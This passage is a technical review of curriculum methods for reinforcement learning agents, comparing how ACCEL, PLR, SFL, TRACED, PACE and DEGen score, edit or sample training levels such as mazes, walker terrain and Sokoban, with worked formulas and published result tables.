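δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

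Here rₜ is the reward, sₜ is the agent's situation and γ is the discount on later rewards. Positive value loss adds up these errors from each step to the end of the episode, replaces negative sums with zero and takes the average over the episode's T steps:

Score = (1/T) · Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) · δₖ , 0 )

The inner sum estimates how much better the agent did than predicted. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) introduced this estimate. λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later steps count in the sum. When λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus the first prediction.

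In an example three-step episode with γ and λ both set to 1, the agent reaches the goal at the end and receives a reward of 0.8. Its value estimates at the three steps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Step | Value estimate | Temporal-difference error | Surplus over the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |

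The surplus at step 1 is the sum of all three errors, and the surplus at step 2 is the sum of the last two. The score is the average surplus, (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 3, or about 0.47. If the same episode ends in failure, the return is 0 and the differences are −0.2, −0.3 and −0.5. All three count as zero, so the score is 0.

ACCEL estimates regret by how far the agent's return on a level exceeds its value estimate. A successful attempt shows what is possible on the level, while the value estimate reflects what the agent usually achieves, so a large surplus means that the agent can do well there but doesn't do so reliably. Levels that the agent always solves or always fails produce no surplus, because the estimate already matches the result. ACCEL therefore filters out impossible levels without checking whether they are solvable, but it also filters out solvable levels that are still too hard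 for the agent.

Jiang and colleagues, who proposed the score for PLR, called it "highly biased" because it depends on what the current policy achieves. Mead and colleagues found a mismatch between the score and regret. *PACE* (2026) also calls the scores used by PLR and ACCEL imperfect, although both methods perform well in practice.

With the settings from the maze experiments, γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.95, the example's score drops slightly to 0.44. The difference is larger in long episodes, because an error 50 steps ahead is weighted at only about 6%. A failed episode can then score above zero if the agent's prospects improve sharply and, much later, worsen slowly.

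The first score of a new or edited level also depends partly on luck, because it comes from one short stretch of play. In the maze, this is 256 steps, barely longer than a single failed episode. If the agent solves a maze one time in five, it will probably fail during that stretch, and ACCEL may discard a maze the agent could have learned from.

Jiang and colleagues proposed a second score, Maximum Monte Carlo, that is less affected by such luck. It replaces the current episode's return with the highest return the agent has ever had on that level. If the agent has already earned 0.8 on the example level, a later failure with the same value estimates still gives a score of 0.47. This helps with levels the agent has solved before, but not with a newly edited level that it fails on the first attempt.

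### Why small edits should preserve regret

Editing a high-regret level is only worthwhile if its neighbours tend to have high regret too. Parker-Holder and colleagues call this their key assumption, and suppose that regret varies smoothly with a level's parameters, so a few edits change it only a little. Editing one high-regret level then produces many more, which random sampling would rarely find in a large design space.

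A small edit can sharply lower a maze's regret. If the only route to the goal runs through a corridor one cell wide, adding one block there seals it, and the regret drops to zero. Removing a block can be just as drastic if it opens a shortcut. Terrain usually changes more gradually, but an edit may still widen a gap that a good walker can just cross into one that no walker can.

A small change to a level can make it a very different problem. In *The Unexpected Consequence of Incremental Design Changes*, Sturtevant, Decroocq and colleagues (2020) tried every possible change of a single terrain tile in 108 levels of Snakebird, a puzzle game about moving snake-like birds to an exit. The largest effect came from turning one piece of ground into a spike, which raised the shortest solution from 27 moves to 58. A random change will usually do much less, and the length of the solution isn't the same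 thing as regret.

Parker-Holder and colleagues cite the same study in ACCEL's favour, as evidence that small changes produce variety. They show three edits of one maze in which the agent's first view is much the same. In one, it can reach the goal by going up or left, in another the goal is on the left, and in the third the left path is blocked. An agent that had memorised one route would fail on the others. This reasonably explains why editing might help, but it is in tension with the smoothness assumption, because the edits have to be large enough to change what the agent must do and small enough to keep the level within its ability.

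Editing can work even if a small edit sometimes changes a level's regret a lot. If ACCEL accidentally blocks the route to a maze's goal, the agent wastes one attempt on the maze without learning from it. ACCEL then discards the maze because its score is low. Even if most edits fail, editing helps as long as edited levels qualify for the buffer more often than random ones. Comparing those two rates would be a more direct test of editing than asking whether regret is smooth.

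Later work suggests that very small edits work less well than larger ones. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) used ACCEL to design tasks and levels together, and found that making one edit at a time cut performance by about 40%, while making three cut it by about 15%. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) tried 5, 10 and 20 edits per maze in *minimax*, a faster re-implementation of ACCEL and its relatives. They chose 20, the largest number they tried, so the best number may be higher.

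There is also some evidence that surviving edited levels get harder as the agent improves. Parker-Holder and colleagues saved their maze agent after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 updates and tested all four versions on levels from a single line of descent. Every version could solve the level at generation 27, where the 5,000-update agent had the highest positive value loss. By generation 63, only the two latest versions earned a high return. This is the desired pattern, but a line lasts 63 generations only if its edits keep working, so this one may not be typical.

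### What the guarantee covers

ACCEL keeps the usual theoretical guarantee of regret-based training, called minimax regret. At a Nash equilibrium, no policy has a lower worst-case regret than the agent's.

ACCEL's version of it comes from the theory that Jiang and colleagues developed for PLR. They treat training as a game between the agent and two teachers. One teacher chooses levels with the highest regret and supplies a share p of the training, while the other supplies the rest at random. They proved that at equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the smallest achievable value by at most

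2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the upper and lower limits on the expected return. If returns run from 0 to 1 and the regret-seeking teacher supplies 90% of the training, the excess is at most 0.2. At 50% the limit is 1, which is no help because regret can't be larger than 1 anyway. If the agent never trains on the random teacher's levels, the excess disappears. This is why ACCEL switches learning off whenever the agent plays a new or edited level.

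Two conditions are hard to meet in practice: training has to reach an equilibrium, and the teacher has to choose from all possible levels by their true regret. ACCEL instead estimates regret with positive value loss and chooses from the few thousand levels it has found. A solvable maze that the agent always fails may have the highest regret, yet positive value loss can give it a score of zero. The agent could then appear to have finished learning by this measure while its worst-case regret was still large.

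The teacher and agent can reach an equilibrium while the agent still has room to improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that some regret is unavoidable when the agent can't see everything it needs to know. Suppose an agent has to choose between two corridors that look identical, and no policy can bring its regret below 0.4. Suppose it also has a regret of 0.3 on some other levels, which it could reduce to zero with practice. A teacher that always picks the highest regret will keep presenting the corridors, so the agent never practises the levels where it could improve. This is still an equilibrium because the agent's worst-case regret is already as low as it can be.

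The guarantee applies equally to the robust version of PLR, which doesn't edit levels. It therefore can't explain why ACCEL might do better, and the argument for editing rests on the experiments.

### Mazes designed by people

In the main maze experiment, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained agents on 15 × 15 grids for 20,000 updates. PLR and domain randomisation drew random levels with up to 60 blocks. One version of ACCEL started from these random levels and another from empty rooms. The researchers ran each method five times and gave each trained agent 100 attempts at each of 12 held-out environments. The figures below show the share of successful attempts.

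| Test | Domain randomisation | PLR | ACCEL, random start | ACCEL, empty start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Sixteen rooms, second version | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Large corridor | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Four rooms | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Branching maze | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Both versions of ACCEL were significantly better than PLR on average (p < 0.05), but results on individual mazes were much less certain. On the branching maze, for instance, the standard errors were around 0.2, so the differences between the methods there mean little. PAIRED averaged 0.39 and the lowest-return adversary averaged 0.05, but those figures are less directly comparable because they came from earlier experiments with about 30,000 updates.

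Parker-Holder and colleagues chose ACCEL's settings by its performance on three mazes (the labyrinth, the branching maze and one of the sixteen-room layouts) that they also used in the final test. This could have favoured ACCEL, since they tried several combinations of editor and replay rate for it. But removing the three mazes barely changes the averages. PLR then gets 0.72 and the two versions of ACCEL get 0.89 and 0.91, so the overlap doesn't explain ACCEL's lead.

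The 2023 re-implementation, *minimax*, is a more serious challenge. Jiang and colleagues tuned each method's settings and trained ten agents with each for 30,000 updates. ACCEL solved 83% of the test mazes and PLR solved 82%. When they ran the older code for comparison, ACCEL solved 75% and PLR 71%. The new versions used Maximum Monte Carlo instead of positive value loss, and ACCEL made 20 edits instead of 5, so this isn't an exact repetition of the 2022 experiment. It is also unclear why the older code produced a smaller gap than before. But Jiang, Dennis and two other researchers on the 2023 paper had also worked on ACCEL, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the small gap. Careful tuning seems able to bring PLR close to ACCEL on mazes of this size.

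### Much larger mazes

Parker-Holder and colleagues then tested the agents they had trained on 15 × 15 grids, without further training, in random mazes of 51 × 51 cells. The agents had more than 5,000 steps per attempt, compared with 250 in training. ACCEL succeeded in 53% of attempts and PLR in 25%, while the other methods failed.

The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping a wall on one side until they reached the exit. The rule works in these mazes because all their walls are connected, and it doesn't require the agent to remember where it has been. ACCEL's agents had therefore learned a strategy that works in mazes much larger than their training levels. An agent trained on randomly scattered blocks would gain less from learning the rule, because following the edge of an isolated block only leads back to where it started. The result doesn't show that the agents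 could map a large maze or solve one with disconnected walls.

All the methods did poorly in mazes of 101 × 101 cells. ACCEL succeeded in 8% of attempts when it had started from empty rooms and 7% when it had started from random levels, while PLR and domain randomisation each succeeded in 4%. These rates are so low that ACCEL's lead is weak evidence of better navigation.

### The lava grid

The lava grid is only 7 × 7 cells, and the agent can see all of it. Touching lava ends the episode with no reward, so random exploration is dangerous. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained each method five times for 1,000 updates.

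ACCEL's agents always reached the goal in an empty room, and PLR's did about 96% of the time. With ten lava tiles, ACCEL scored 0.49 and PLR scored 0.30 or 0.35, depending on how the generator placed the lava. With 20 tiles, ACCEL scored 0.35 and the better version of PLR scored 0.25, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.06. On a human-designed lava crossing, ACCEL scored only 0.05, the same as one version of domain randomisation.

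These gains are modest, and the larger ones are on levels that the random generator could also have produced. Parker-Holder and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, which seems right. The experiment also doesn't test random edits, because ACCEL used its learned editor here.

### The walker with eight parameters

ACCEL's advantage over PLR was largest on the walker. Parker-Holder and colleagues let all eight terrain parameters vary, including those for stairs, and trained ten agents with each method for 30,000 updates. ACCEL started from nearly flat courses. The comparison also included ALP-GMM, which samples terrain from regions of the parameter space where the agent's performance has recently changed fastest.

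They tested the agents on the basic walker course, on the original Hardcore course and on four courses with a single type of obstacle. The stumps were 2 high, the gaps were 5 wide, the roughness was 5, and the stairs had five steps with a height setting of 2. These are the average returns:

| Test course | Domain randomisation | ALP-GMM | PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 262 | 302 | 304 | 318 |
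| Hardcore | 24 | 30 | 83 | 236 |
| Stairs | 23 | 22 | 48 | 92 |
| Gaps | 11 | 99 | 46 | 133 |
| Stumps | −5 | −22 | 8 | 189 |
| Rough ground | 52 | 45 | 127 | 249 |

On the five harder courses, ACCEL averaged 180 and PLR averaged 62. On most of them, the difference is much too large to be luck. The exception is the gaps, where ACCEL's standard error was 39 and ALP-GMM scored only a little lower. Stairs remained hard for every method.

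Tuning is less of a worry here than in the mazes. Parker-Holder and colleagues chose the basic learning settings using domain randomisation, then tried different buffer sizes, replay rates and replay rules for PLR. The only extra setting they tuned for ACCEL was the number of edits, from one to four. The easy start is a bigger concern. When ACCEL started from random terrain instead, its average over all six courses fell from 203 to 141, compared with 103 for PLR.

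None of the agents fully solved the Hardcore course, which requires an average return of 300 over 100 attempts. To see whether the learning algorithm was the obstacle, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained an identical agent on that course alone for a billion steps. It reached 239, while the ACCEL agent reached 236 after training that also prepared it for other terrain. Getting further would probably take a better learning algorithm or a larger network, as well as a better curriculum.

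By February 2025, *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) had called ACCEL the state of the art in its field. More recent results on other walking robots are more mixed. In Gilewicz and colleagues' 2026 benchmark on four-legged robots, ACCEL did better than PLR on some measures and worse on others, even for the same robot.

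## The case for random levels that the agent sometimes solves

ACCEL's edits help only if its score picks the right levels to edit. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) argues that it doesn't. In the paper's experiments, PLR and ACCEL mostly stored levels that the agent had already mastered, because the two usual stand-ins for regret, positive value loss and Maximum Monte Carlo, poorly predict what it can still learn. The paper's alternative uses neither regret nor editing. It draws thousands of random levels, runs the agent several times on each, and trains it on those it solves about half the time.

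### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues score a level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level. They took the formula from ProCuRL, a curriculum method published in 2023.

| Success rate, p | Learnability, p(1 − p) | Failure rate, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the last column is also the agent's regret on a solvable level. Regret and learnability are both 0 on a mastered level. They differ most on a solvable level that the agent always fails, where regret is at its highest and learnability is 0.

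The formula multiplies p, the chance of a success the agent can learn from, by 1 − p, how far its success rate can still rise. The product roughly estimates how much the agent will improve with practice. The ProCuRL paper proves, for two simple learning problems, that choosing the level with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each step. For a neural network in a maze, the formula is only a plausible rule of thumb.

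### What the existing scores pick out

Rutherford and colleagues tested the scores in JaxNav, a simulator they had built. A wheeled robot has to cross an 11 × 11 metre map, of which up to 60% is wall, using laser distance readings and the direction of the goal. They collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bands of their best PLR agent's success rate, from 0 to 1. Then they ran the agent on these levels again and compared each level's scores with its success rate.

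Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores were so scattered that many mastered levels ranked alongside half-solved ones. *No Regrets* states in its abstract that the scores correlate with success rate and not with regret, which is rather strong for a slight correlation measured on one agent in one environment. A safer claim would be that the scores carry little information about success rate or regret.

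The contents of the level buffers are stronger evidence. These figures are averages over training, from three runs of each method:

| Levels | Success rate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR's buffer, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| PLR's buffer, Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL's buffer, positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL's buffer, Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Unfiltered random levels | 0.69 | 0.01 |
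| Random levels selected for learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

By this measure, ACCEL's buffer was no better than a set of random levels. The agent solved the buffer's levels more often, partly because ACCEL uses its scores to filter out the impossible levels that a random set includes. But ACCEL replaced them with levels the agent had already mastered. Outdated scores could explain some of this, because ACCEL rescores a level only when the agent replays it, and in a buffer of thousands, the agent will have mastered some levels since they were last scored. That can't be the full explanation, because the 50 levels with the highest scores, which are replayed and therefore rescored most often, also had very low learnability.

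### How positive value loss goes wrong

In each of three example mazes, the best possible return is 0.9. Positive value loss counts only the amount by which returns exceed the agent's value estimates. For simplicity, we assume that the agent's value estimate stays constant throughout an episode and that later steps are not discounted.

| Maze | Success rate | Value estimate | Regret | Average positive value loss | Learnability |
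|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| Always solved but undervalued | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

In the first maze, the agent's estimated and actual returns are both 0, so the score is 0 although regret is as high as it can be. In the middle maze, a success beats the estimate by 0.45 and a failure counts as 0, for an average of 0.225. In the last maze, the agent always takes the best route, but its estimated return is only 0.6. Every attempt therefore beats the estimate by 0.3, although there is nothing left to learn about solving the maze. As a result, ACCEL would rank the mastered maze above the half-solved one.

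Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value estimates cause the problem. An agent that sees only a small part of a level can't predict its return well, and its errors feed into the scores. The undervalued maze is consistent with this explanation. A corridor in an easy maze can look the same as one in a hard maze, so the agent's estimate will fall somewhere between the returns it gets in the two mazes. If the agent correctly expected a return of 0.9, the maze's score would drop to 0.

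With accurate estimates, positive value loss would in fact be very close to learnability. Suppose that each success earns R and the agent succeeds with probability p. The correct estimate at the start is pR, and a success exceeds it by R − pR. Since this happens in a share p of attempts, the average is

p(R − pR) = R · p(1 − p)

or learnability multiplied by R. Positive value loss can therefore be seen as a noisy measure of learnability, which would explain the weak correlation in JaxNav. Under the same assumptions, Maximum Monte Carlo gives R(1 − p), which is the true regret once the agent has found the best route at least once.

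However, bad value estimates don't explain why the maze that the agent never solves scores 0. An estimate of 0 is correct there, so better estimates or a switch to learnability would still give it a score of 0.

Two further experiments support the view that the problem lies in the scores, not in the idea of regret. In the first, Rutherford and colleagues selected JaxNav levels by 1 − p, but only from levels they knew to be solvable, so the score was close to true regret. This worked about as well as learnability. Without the solvability check, it did poorly because it favoured impossible levels. In the second, switching from Maximum Monte Carlo to learnability improved PLR and ACCEL, and switching the new method to positive value loss made it worse.

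### Sampling for learnability

The new method, sampling for learnability (SFL), has no editor and doesn't carry scores over from one round to the next. With the settings for mazes, each round works as follows:

1. SFL draws 25,000 random levels.
2. The agent plays each one for 2,000 steps with learning switched off, and SFL records its success rate.
3. SFL keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability.
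4. The agent trains for 100 updates, half on levels from this set and half on new random ones.
5. SFL discards the set and starts again.

In JaxNav it draws 5,000 levels, keeps 100 and trains only on those, for 50 updates.

The large number of draws is necessary because useful levels are rare. Random levels had an average learnability of 0.01, compared with 0.22 for selected ones. If every random level had either zero learnability or as much as the average selected level, only about one in 20 would be worth keeping.

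Even 2,000 steps give a coarse estimate of the success rate. In a maze with a limit of 250 steps, the agent may get only eight attempts. An agent that solves the maze one time in 20 has a 66% chance of failing all eight, which would give the maze a score of 0.

The search also takes far more simulation than the training. Each round in the maze uses 50 million steps to choose levels and about 6.6 million to train on them. This was practical for Rutherford and colleagues because their simulators run up to 25,000 levels at once on a graphics card, and because testing an agent doesn't involve computing updates to it. Choosing the levels took 2.2 seconds per round, and training took 35. A full maze run took about 29 minutes with either method, though SFL was slightly faster than ACCEL. With four robots in JaxNav, SFL took 25 hours and ACCEL took 18. On a slow simulator that can't run many levels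 in parallel, the search could easily take longer than the training.

### The 2024 results

Rutherford and colleagues compared the methods in four settings: JaxNav with one robot, JaxNav with four, mazes with up to 60 wall blocks, and XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose rules and goals change from task to task. They left ACCEL out of the XLand-Minigrid comparison because the tasks come from a fixed database of three million, so ACCEL has nothing to edit.

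They considered hand-designed test levels too arbitrary to measure robustness, so they added a test of each agent's worst cases. They drew 10,000 random levels that they knew to be solvable, ran the agent ten times on each and picked the levels where it did worst. Because some levels would be in that group only through bad luck, they then ran the agent on those levels again and reported the new success rate.

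With one robot, all the methods did about equally well over all 10,000 levels, but SFL was clearly better on the worst ones. With four robots, PLR and ACCEL did no better than plain domain randomisation, while SFL beat all three. In the mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed tests, and SFL was better only in the worst cases. SFL also beat PLR and domain randomisation in XLand-Minigrid.

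Tuning probably doesn't explain these results, since ACCEL had 270 tuning runs in JaxNav and SFL had 60. The choice of test levels is a bigger concern. The worst-case levels come from the same random generator that SFL trains on, whereas ACCEL's edits tend to produce levels with more walls than the generator usually places. The hardest of 10,000 random levels may be much easier than the hardest level someone could build. An agent trained on edited levels might have an advantage on unusual layouts, and this test would rarely show it.

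SFL and ACCEL look about equal on designed mazes. Mead and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight such mazes in 2026, and SFL solved 88% while ACCEL solved 86%.

The 2024 experiments also leave out the walker, where ACCEL had its largest advantage over PLR. Learnability needs a clear success or failure, and the walker earns a continuous score. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the return on a level instead, but they didn't test this.

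Rutherford and colleagues tried giving the same score to every level that the agent sometimes solves, whether its success rate was 10% or 90%. This did worse than scoring by learnability but still beat the regret-based methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from leaving out levels that the agent always solves or always fails, rather than from the exact formula.

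### Solvable levels that score zero

Leaving out every level that the agent always fails removes levels that are merely too hard for now, along with the impossible ones. A maze with a blocked goal and a maze that the agent can't solve yet both have a success rate of 0, so they have the same learnability.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which an agent must stay out of unsafe states, such as driving a car in different weather without crashing. The paper describes how an agent can get stuck if its training relies on situations it has already handled safely. A weak agent has few of these to train on, so it gets no better at the rest.

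Feasibility-Guided Exploration, the method of So and colleagues, trains a classifier to recognise situations that can be made safe. It then trains the agent on some situations that the classifier still rejects, along with situations that were solved before but that the current agent handles badly. In one task, a one-legged hopper can fall through a small gap between two platforms. The method came to draw a third of its samples from starting conditions near the gap, and the agent eventually learned to recover there. ACCEL and SFL didn't concentrate on the gap. Across the tasks, So and colleagues report over 50% more coverage of the difficult situations than the best existing method.

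ACCEL was at a disadvantage in this comparison because So and colleagues' version ran every episode to its full length and therefore made fewer updates. The tasks also suit practice on unsolved levels better than a maze does, because the agent loses less reward if it crashes later and so can improve before it ever succeeds. In a maze, every failure earns 0, so an agent that never reaches the goal has almost nothing to learn from. A score of 0 is then a reasonable guess at what the agent would gain from training on the maze now, but a very bad estimate of the agent's regret.

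### When useful random levels are rare

Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that random generation may stop working when the space of possible levels is vast. Experiments by Mead and colleagues give some idea of when that happens. The researchers trained agents on plain mazes, on mazes with a key and a locked door, and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto storage squares. They tested the agents only on hand-designed levels, and PLR and ACCEL used Maximum Monte Carlo here. The figures are average success rates over eight runs.

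| Test | Domain randomisation | SFL | PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mazes | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Key mazes | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Sokoban | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

Sokoban is the clearest case for editing levels rather than sampling them at random. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, since a single unreachable box or storage square makes a level unsolvable. ACCEL can add or remove one box together with its storage square, so its levels can get harder gradually.

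But random generation can't be the only reason for SFL's failure, because PLR also draws random levels and solved 36%. PLR can keep a rare good level for as long as its score stays high, while SFL discards its set every 100 updates and has to search again. Half of SFL's training levels also came straight from the generator, and most of those were impossible. Either could have hurt SFL's performance, but nobody has tested SFL with a permanent buffer in Sokoban. In the key mazes, SFL did more than twice as well as PLR.

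### TRACED

Later researchers have tried to improve the scores without testing each level many times. *TRACED* (2025) keeps ACCEL's loop and adds two terms to positive value loss. Cho, Im and colleagues argue that regret depends partly on how well the agent has learned the effects of its actions, which value estimates alone don't capture. They train a second network to predict what will happen after each action, and add its average error on a level to the score.

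The other term, co-learnability, gives a level credit if training on it seems to help the agent on other levels. TRACED measures how far the scores of the levels it replays in the next round have fallen. If three levels go from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the credit is the average fall, 0.1. Every level from the earlier round gets the same credit, so the credit doesn't show which of them helped.

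After 10,000 updates, TRACED's average success rate on twelve test mazes was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and it used 6% more computing time. On the six walker courses, its average return was 90 against ACCEL's 50, with standard errors of 13 and 11. These walkers were still early in training, as ACCEL's agents had averaged 203 on the same kinds of course in 2022, after three times as many updates and with four times as many simulations running in parallel. Cho and colleagues stopped at 10,000 updates because both methods' results had fluctuated later in a longer trial run in the maze. Their figures are therefore better evidence of faster learning than of a better final agent.

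The prediction error doesn't depend on reward, so a maze that the agent has never solved can now score above zero. Unfortunately, so can an impossible one. When Cho and colleagues made the weight on this term 100 times larger, the success rate in the mazes fell from 70% to 7%. Removing the term gave 60%, and removing co-learnability gave 50%. With five runs of each version and standard errors of up to 10 points, it is hard to say how much either term contributes.

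### Maximised Negative Advantage

Mead and colleagues raised a different objection, that positive value loss ignores cases where the agent does worse than it expected, as it usually will on a hard level. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage, compares the agent's best prospects during an episode with what it actually got.

Suppose an agent's value estimates over three steps are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and it then fails. At the second step its position seemed to be worth 0.6, so a better policy could perhaps have earned about that much. The highest estimates from each step to the end of the episode are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, so the average lost prospect is 0.43. Positive value loss gives this episode 0. The full method also looks ahead over shorter stretches and averages the results, because a single inflated estimate could otherwise dominate the score.

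This deals with the maze that the agent has mastered but undervalues. The agent expected 0.6 and received 0.9, so it lost nothing and the score is 0. But an impossible maze can still look promising for a while, and would then score highly. To prevent this, Mead and colleagues set the score to 0 for any level the agent has never solved, which brings back learnability's blind spot.

A new generator, DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation), makes the maze while the agent explores it. Whenever new cells come into the agent's view, DEGen fills them with walls, open floor or objects before the agent moves again. It gets part of its reward after each stretch of building, whereas PAIRED's generator gets none until the maze is finished. The earlier rewards make it easier for DEGen to learn which choices mattered. It also doesn't build parts of the maze that the agent never sees.

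| Test | ACCEL, positive value loss | ACCEL, Maximum Monte Carlo | ACCEL, new score | DEGen, new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mazes | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Key mazes | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Key mazes, trained on 21 × 21 grids | not run | not run | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Sokoban | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

In the key mazes, changing only the score raised ACCEL's success rate by 18 points or more. But on the larger grids, ACCEL fell to 0.31 even with the new score, while PLR reached 0.43 using the same score. DEGen did much better on the larger grids, but it took about 26 hours per run on the smaller key mazes, compared with less than six for ACCEL.

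In Sokoban, the new score made ACCEL much worse. Mead and colleagues suggest that preferring hard levels helps when most solvable random levels are easy, as in the mazes, but is unnecessary in Sokoban, where most are already hard. If so, the best score depends on the environment.

### Parameter change

PACE, short for Parameter Change Environment Design, ignores both returns and value estimates when it scores a level. It makes a trial update to the agent on a random level, measures how far the agent's parameters moved, and stores the level if they moved far enough. There is no editing. The score is

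S = (1/α) · ‖θ_new − θ_old‖²

where θ stands for the parameters and α is the learning rate. The argument for it is short. If an update follows the slope of the expected return, g, the parameters change by αg. For a small step, the return then rises by about g · αg = α‖g‖², which is equal to S. With a slope of size 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, both come to 0.04.

*PACE* presents this derivation as motivation, not as a description of real training. PPO makes several passes over the same episodes and limits how far the policy can move. A noisy update can also shift the parameters a long way without improving the policy. A maze where the agent never earns a reward gives it little to learn from, so unsolved levels will tend to score low here too.

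On the twelve test mazes, PACE solved 83%, compared with 70% for the original PLR and 65% for both robust PLR and ACCEL. ACCEL's figure is surprisingly low, since Parker-Holder and colleagues reported 90% for it in 2022 on a similar set of twelve mazes, with fewer updates. The *PACE* experiments also used the twelve mazes to choose settings, so the mazes were not a fully independent test.

The second comparison was in Craftax, a survival game with several floors, many kinds of enemy and long chains of goals. After a billion steps, the average rewards on 20 test levels were:

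| Method | Average reward | Learns from newly drawn levels |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 31.2 | Yes |
| Domain randomisation | 27.7 | Yes |
| Original PLR | 25.4 | Yes |
| Robust PLR | 23.8 | No |
| ACCEL | 22.7 | No |

ACCEL did worse than training on random levels with no selection. But the two methods that switch learning off on new levels had the two lowest scores, and PACE left it on in Craftax, which may explain some of its 8.5-point lead over ACCEL. The original PLR is a fairer comparison because, like PACE, it learns from every level and doesn't edit. PACE beat it by 5.8 points. The experiments did not include SFL, which would have been the most direct rival because it also relies on random levels and a better way of scoring them.

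## Whether editing or an easy start produces the gains

ACCEL's main version edits levels and starts with the simplest ones available, while PLR does neither. When ACCEL's agents do better than PLR's, the gain may come from the editing or from the easy start.

The effects of editing and an easy start are difficult to separate because ACCEL's easy start depends on editing. If the generator makes only empty rooms, an agent trained without edits would never see a maze. To test an easy start on its own, researchers need some other way of making the levels harder.

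### Starting from random levels

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* includes runs in which ACCEL edited random levels instead of easy ones. In the mazes, average success was 0.88 with random levels and 0.90 with easy ones, compared with 0.71 for PLR, so an easy start can't explain ACCEL's lead there. Editing may not be the only cause, though, because ACCEL also replayed stored levels more often than PLR did.

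On the walker, the starting levels mattered much more. These are average returns over ten runs:

| Test course | PLR | ACCEL, random start | ACCEL, easy start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 304 | 317 | 318 |
| Hardcore | 83 | 163 | 236 |
| Stairs | 48 | 59 | 92 |
| Gaps | 46 | 50 | 133 |
| Stumps | 8 | 45 | 189 |
| Rough ground | 127 | 212 | 249 |
| Average | 103 | 141 | 203 |

The main version of ACCEL scored 100 points higher than PLR, and 38 of those points came with editing and 62 with the easy start. The split varies a lot by course. Editing random terrain clearly helped on rough ground and on the Hardcore course, but barely helped on gaps. On the stumps, the random-start version had a standard error of 50, so probably only a few runs learned to clear them.

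The likely reason is that random terrain is often far too hard for an untrained agent, and edits are small. Gaps can be up to 10 wide, and one edit changes a gap parameter by 0.4. Reducing that parameter from 8 to 2 takes 15 edits in the same direction, and each edit picks one of eight parameters at random. Random mazes don't have this problem because they are mostly open.

The 62 points don't measure the effect of easy levels alone, because ACCEL still needed edits to turn nearly flat ground into hard terrain. An easy start may also be unavailable in some environments. Parker-Holder and colleagues cite a hide-and-seek game, where a level that is simple for the agents may be complicated to design.

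### Random levels in place of edits

A second maze experiment replaced ACCEL's edited levels with extra random ones and kept the rest of the method. All versions started from random levels and trained for 10,000 updates. Average success on eleven test mazes was 0.79 with editing and 0.58 without it. Since the starting levels and the scoring were the same, this is the most direct evidence that editing matters.

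Editing helped mostly in the labyrinths and branching mazes. Across these five mazes, the published results average 0.80 with edits and 0.42 without. Across the six layouts made of rooms, crossings and corridors, the averages are 0.80 and 0.75. The mazes were grouped after the results were known, and standard errors on single mazes were as high as 0.28, so this comparison is tentative. But the pattern makes sense, because scattered blocks rarely form long, winding routes, while repeated edits can extend a promising one.

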